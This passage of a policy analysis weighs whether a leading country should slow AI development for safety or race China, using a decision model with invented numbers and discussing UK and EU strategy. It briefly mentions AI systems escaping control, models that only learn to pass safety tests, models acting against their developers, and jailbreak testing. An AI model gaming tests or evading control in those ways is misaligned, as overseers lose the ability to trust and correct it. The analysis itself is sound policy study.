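| Proposal to slow down, September 2026 | United States, by six to nine months on most estimates | An extra year or two for safety work | Trump refused, and Anthropic delayed training by at least six weeks | Too early to tell |
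| AI Manhattan Project, 2024 | Neither country clearly, according to the commission | Reaching AGI first | The administration relied on private companies | Nobody knows whether a sprint would provoke sabotage |
| Talks with China, 2026 | United States, by six to nine months | Staying ahead while reducing shared dangers | A dialogue and a channel for incidents | No agreement on pace |

No government in the real cases gave up part of its lead to make a technology safer. Companies have done so, but they gave up only weeks or a few months. There is therefore much more evidence about racing than about caution, but this doesn't show that racing works better.

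### The conditions that separate the strategies

A leader faces two dangers, losing control of AI and being overtaken. Call the harm from them *L* and *O*. Slowing down lowers the chance of losing control by *a* and raises the chance of being overtaken by *b*. A government that wants to keep the expected harm as low as possible should slow down if

*a* × *L* > *b* × *O*

or, in another form, if *L* ÷ *O* > *b* ÷ *a*. Six conditions determine whether that is true.

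- **Size and durability of the lead.** A larger lead keeps *b* small and favours caution. So does a lead that the country could soon regain, for example because it has far more chips. Speed makes most sense if the lead lasts only while the leader keeps running and would be hard to win back.
- **Chance of losing control.** If it is tiny, caution has little to remove, which favours speed. A high chance favours caution.
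- **Effect of extra time.** If developers know what they would fix, *a* is large and caution pays. If nobody knows how to fix the problem, the country gives up its lead for very little.
- **Harm from a rival's victory.** The worse it would be, the stronger the case for speed.
- **Carefulness of the rival.** A careless rival usually favours speed, because it might lose control of its own AI once it was ahead. A careful one favours caution.
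- **Compounding gains.** If a small advantage grows by itself, being overtaken may be permanent, which favours speed. But the same rapid progress makes losing control more likely, which favours caution.

Trump and Amodei both want the United States to stay ahead of China, but they differ mainly over the chance of losing control of AI, which Trump has called a hoax. If Trump is right, *a* is close to zero and no lead is large enough to justify slowing down. Better estimates of the lead would not settle their argument.

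### A worked decision

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country has a moderate lead. At full speed, it has a 10% chance of losing control of its AI and a 5% chance of being overtaken. If it slows by six months, those chances become 5% and 15%. Slowing lowers the chance of losing control by 5 percentage points and raises the chance of being overtaken by 10, so slowing is the better choice if losing control is more than twice as bad as being overtaken.

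With a smaller lead, the same six months might raise the chance of being overtaken from 5% to 45%. Losing control would then have to be more than eight times as bad as being overtaken to justify the delay.

The value of the extra time matters just as much. If six months of safety work cut the chance of losing control only from 10% to 9%, losing control would have to be more than ten times as bad with the moderate lead, and more than 40 times as bad with the smaller lead.

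Nobody knows the real values. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, thinks there is a greater than 10% chance that AI kills all humans within a decade, according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI 'risks'*, but that is one person's judgement. It is even harder to say how much extra time would help. In November the AI Security Institute (2026), which tests frontier models for the British government, wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham about the limits of current safety techniques. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that the institute saw "no reliable evidence they will be adequate" for much more capable systems. That is a reason to want more time, though it also raises doubt that six months would be enough.

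Both dangers also vary widely in severity. Losing control of AI could mean human extinction, which most people would consider far more than eight times as bad as a Chinese lead in AI. But the attack on Hugging Face was also a loss of control, and it did little damage. Being overtaken could mean anything from lost sales to military defeat. A government should compare the average harm of each danger, though it is easy to compare the worst version of one with a mild version of the other by mistake.

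A government could rationally accept a one-month slowdown but refuse a six-month one. The first month probably does the least harm, because almost all of the lead remains, and it may achieve the most, because companies can start with problems they already know how to fix.

### When the rival is careless

If the rival is careless, being overtaken brings a further chance, *r*, that the rival loses control once it is ahead. The harm from being overtaken rises from *O* to *O* + *rL*, and slowing down pays only if

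*L* ÷ *O* > *b* ÷ (*a* − *rb*)

provided that *a* is greater than *rb*. Otherwise it never pays. The table applies this to the invented numbers above.

| Chance that the rival loses control once ahead | How many times worse losing control must be, with the moderate lead | With the smaller lead |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2 | 8 |
| 10% | 2.5 | 40 |
| 30% | 5 | Slowing never pays |
| 50% | Slowing never pays | Slowing never pays |

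So someone who is very afraid of losing control of AI can still have good reason to oppose a long slowdown. With the smaller lead, slowing down is no longer worthwhile once the rival's chance of losing control reaches 12.5%, only slightly more than the leader's chance at full speed.

However, this calculation assumes that a careless rival is dangerous only if it gets ahead. A rival that stays six months behind might build the same dangerous system six months later. If nobody used those months to prepare, the rival's carelessness would do the same damage whether or not the leader slowed down, so it would not be a reason to prefer either strategy. Staying ahead of a careless rival is useful mainly if the leader builds defences in the meantime, or persuades the rival to be more careful.

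Compounding gains change the result less than one might expect. If they make being overtaken three times as bad, because the loser can never catch up, then with the moderate lead and a careful rival, losing control would have to be more than six times as bad as an ordinary defeat to justify a slowdown. But if the faster progress also raises the chance of losing control to 30% at full speed and 15% after a slowdown, that threshold falls back to two.

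### What to measure while a policy runs

A government needs to know whether its policy is working before either danger arrives. In the podcast *Peril and Promise in the U.S.-China AI Race* (Chivvis and Kahl, 2025), Colin Kahl, the Pentagon's policy chief under Biden, lists five AI races. Four are to build the best models, use AI in the economy, spread it abroad, and adopt it in government and defence. The fifth is a race to the bottom, which he would avoid. He thought the United States was ahead on models and computing power, but that China was close or ahead in almost all the other races. A government that tracked only the best models could easily overestimate how well it was doing.

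| Strategy | Measure | Sign of success | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Gap in months | It holds or grows | The best models may be unreleased |
| Speed | Share of the world's compute | It holds or grows | The chips may be doing something other than frontier research |
| Speed | Adoption | More firms earn more by using AI | Counting users doesn't show what they gain |
| Speed | Military use | Forces have systems that work in the field | Exercises may not resemble a war |
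| Speed | Incidents caused | Few, and minor | Companies may miss them or keep quiet |
| Caution | Safety work completed | Repaired problems don't come back in new conditions | A model may only have learned to pass the tests |
| Caution | Problems found before release | Testers find them before users do | A higher count may mean better tests or worse models |
| Caution | Security against theft | Hired attackers fail to steal a model | Real thieves may be better, and nobody may notice them |
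| Caution | Months given up | As few as the safety work requires | A company can call an ordinary delay a pause |

Adoption is particularly hard to measure well. In *America is Running the Wrong AI Race*, Klaassen and McDonald (2026) argue that wide use of AI matters more than having the best model, and that China may be years ahead in adoption. They point out that China has 18 fully automated port terminals, with 27 more under construction, and deploys more industrial robots than the rest of the world combined. But ports and factories were automating long before today's models existed, so these figures are mostly evidence of industrial strength. They also cite an MIT finding that 95% of AI deployments in the United States had no measurable effect on profit or loss. This is more relevant to the value of a lead, because a firm that earns nothing from today's models may not gain much from slightly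 better ones.

Klaassen and McDonald also argue that safety work would speed up adoption, because people avoid technology they don't trust. In a survey they cite, 72% of people in China said they trusted AI, compared with 32% in the United States and other Western democracies. The argument is plausible, but the survey is poor evidence for it, because people in China trust AI more even though Chinese developers publish fewer safety tests than American ones.

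The best measures of caution come from outsiders who repeat the same test over time. Testers at the AI Security Institute recorded how long they needed to find a universal jailbreak, a general way around a model's safety rules. The time rose from minutes to several hours between generations of models, about a 40-fold improvement, according to DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. The testers could still bypass the safeguards of every system they tested. The test measures protection against misuse, but a model that resists jailbreaks could still act against its developer.

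A government should want to give up as few months of lead as possible for any given improvement in safety. When Amodei called Anthropic's six-week delay "very substantial" in such a close race (The Business Times' *Beyond our control*), he was describing the time the company gave up rather than any gain in safety.

Both strategies need a measure of how close companies are to recursive self-improvement, and one hardly exists yet. Rishi Sunak, a former British prime minister who advises Anthropic, asked for a clearer picture of this in September, according to NDTV's *Governments Should Listen* (2026). A government that favoured speed would want to know whether its lead was about to compound, and a cautious one when to slow down.

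### Why success is hard to see

Even with good measures, a government cannot know what would have happened under the other policy. In the worked example, the country has a 90% chance of keeping control if it races and a 95% chance if it slows down, so if it keeps control, it learns very little about whether it chose well. It would not learn much from staying ahead either, since the chance of that is 95% if it races and 85% if it slows down. It might also have stayed ahead because its rival made mistakes.

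Failure would be easier to recognise, but perhaps only when it was too late to correct. The AI Security Institute warned Burnham in a letter that signs of recursive self-improvement may appear only after it has begun, according to UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee*. A government that waited for clear evidence before slowing down could act too late, as could one that slowed down and waited for proof that its rival had overtaken it.

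Near misses are more useful than disasters for judging a policy, because there are more of them. If developers had to report every time an AI system got past its restrictions, a government could see whether such events were becoming rarer or less serious for a given amount of AI use. The government would have to account for better detection, which would raise the count at first.

Governments are probably biased towards speed because officials can point to a model at the top of a ranking, while nobody can identify an accident that a slowdown prevented.

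### Governments without a lead

The United Kingdom and the members of the European Union have no frontier lead to protect or give up. CERRE's *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026) counts Britain among the "middle powers", which cannot match the United States or China and mostly depend on foreign companies. If one of them slowed its own developers, it would lose little ground in the race, but it would also do little to stop an American or Chinese system from escaping control, and it would still suffer the consequences if one did. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The race worth winning* sees an advantage for these countries in staying out of a race they were never going to win. They can concentrate on other things, but staying out doesn't make them safer.

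British policy changed quickly in 2026. The title of one UK government announcement, *UK will win AI race as Chancellor sets out economic big choices*, resembled American rhetoric. By April, Kendall (2026), the technology secretary, had set a more modest aim in *Rebuilding Britain for the new world*. She wanted Britain to depend less on others in the areas that mattered most and to gain leverage by becoming "an indispensable partner". She also planned to work on AI security with France, Germany and Canada (Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026)).

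Testing is Britain's best claim to be indispensable. In the autumn the government gave the AI Security Institute another £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The American government's testing body receives about an eighth as much a year as the British institute, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). *Budget Bytes* (2026), by techUK, a trade body that had lobbied for the money, puts the whole AI package at over £700 million, including over £415 million for AI security and £140 million for British AI companies and related schemes. These figures leave out a £500 million fund for British companies that the government had already announced, so Britain has not given up on building its own AI.

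But the institute can test only the models that companies let it see. In September the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute. According to LBC, the government replied that the institute still worked closely with Anthropic and had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. Both statements could be true, but the institute has less leverage than Kendall hoped for because its access depends on companies' goodwill.

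On 30 November Burnham called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He wants the G20 group of large economies to sign a "Manchester Compact" when Britain leads it in 2027. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four principles for it:

- People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
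- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves the public and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

None of these restricts how fast companies develop AI, so even a government this worried has not formally asked those ahead in AI to give up any of their lead time. The leaders' summit is in November 2027, and Burnham admits that the world cannot wait until then to act. He also needs American support, and Trump has said that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president.

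The European Union worries more about access. When the US government restricted Anthropic's newest models in June as a precaution, European governments saw the danger of a "kill switch" that lets a foreign power cut off technology they depend on. According to The National's *Don't be a spectator* (2026), 70–80% of Europeans use American AI models. If the leading country does not consult its allies, its caution can therefore look to them like coercion.

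More than 100 experts advised the EU's AI Office on how to respond. The European Commission's *AI Office publishes frontier AI expert findings* (2026), which does not set out official policy, reports their view that the next one to two years could be decisive. They want Europe to build its own frontier models and secure access to other countries' models, because weaker models are an imperfect substitute for frontier ones. They think Europe can use its large market, industry and regulatory power to bargain. Europe has about 5% of the world's AI computing capacity and 15% of its economic output, according to Agenda Digitale's *Intelligenza artificiale, la via per la sovranità secondo l'AI Office* (2026).

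A blueprint that the Commission's industrial AI envoy presented on 30 November would raise Europe's share of world computing capacity to 15% by 2030. Fakti's *EU Has 18 Months to Catch Up with the US and China* notes that the plan is only advisory. It is also very ambitious, because the rest of the world is adding capacity too. As a hypothetical example, if world capacity doubled every year for four years, Europe's would have to grow 48-fold.

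The blueprint concentrates on using AI in fields such as health care, manufacturing and robotics, which is closer to China's strategy of wide adoption than to Washington's focus on building the best models. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* recommends a similar approach, with countries pooling what they cannot afford alone, though it warns that China is already strong in robotics. Adoption alone does not remove dependence on foreign AI. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, said that if Europe relied on foreign AI, "our progress will be at the mercy of others" (Yeni Şafak's *Von der Leyen urges Europe to accelerate AI adoption and tech sovereignty*).

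A country can also accept dependence in exchange for good terms. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) gives the example of the United Arab Emirates, which gave up hopes of full independence for privileged access to American AI. The UAE could offer money and energy that American companies wanted. Countries with less to offer would probably get worse terms.

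Forcing the leaders to stop is a much less realistic aim for middle powers. In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Leicht discusses a proposal by two AI safety organisations, Conjecture and ControlAI, for these countries to threaten to sabotage an ally's critical digital infrastructure. He objects that each country would gain a great deal by abandoning the joint effort.

Governments without a lead would benefit more if American companies slowed their research than if they only delayed releasing finished models. Slower research would reduce the shared danger and give European developers a better chance of catching up. If the companies only delayed release, Europe would go without tools it needs for defence, and the models could still escape during internal use. Britain and the EU should therefore prefer limits on research, together with early access for their testers and the people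 who defend their networks.

Countries without a lead need different measures for their policies than the leader does. Britain could count how many frontier models its AI Security Institute tests before the developers start using them internally, and how often the developers make changes because of those tests. The EU could test whether its hospitals and power grids would keep working if an American supplier cut them off for a month.
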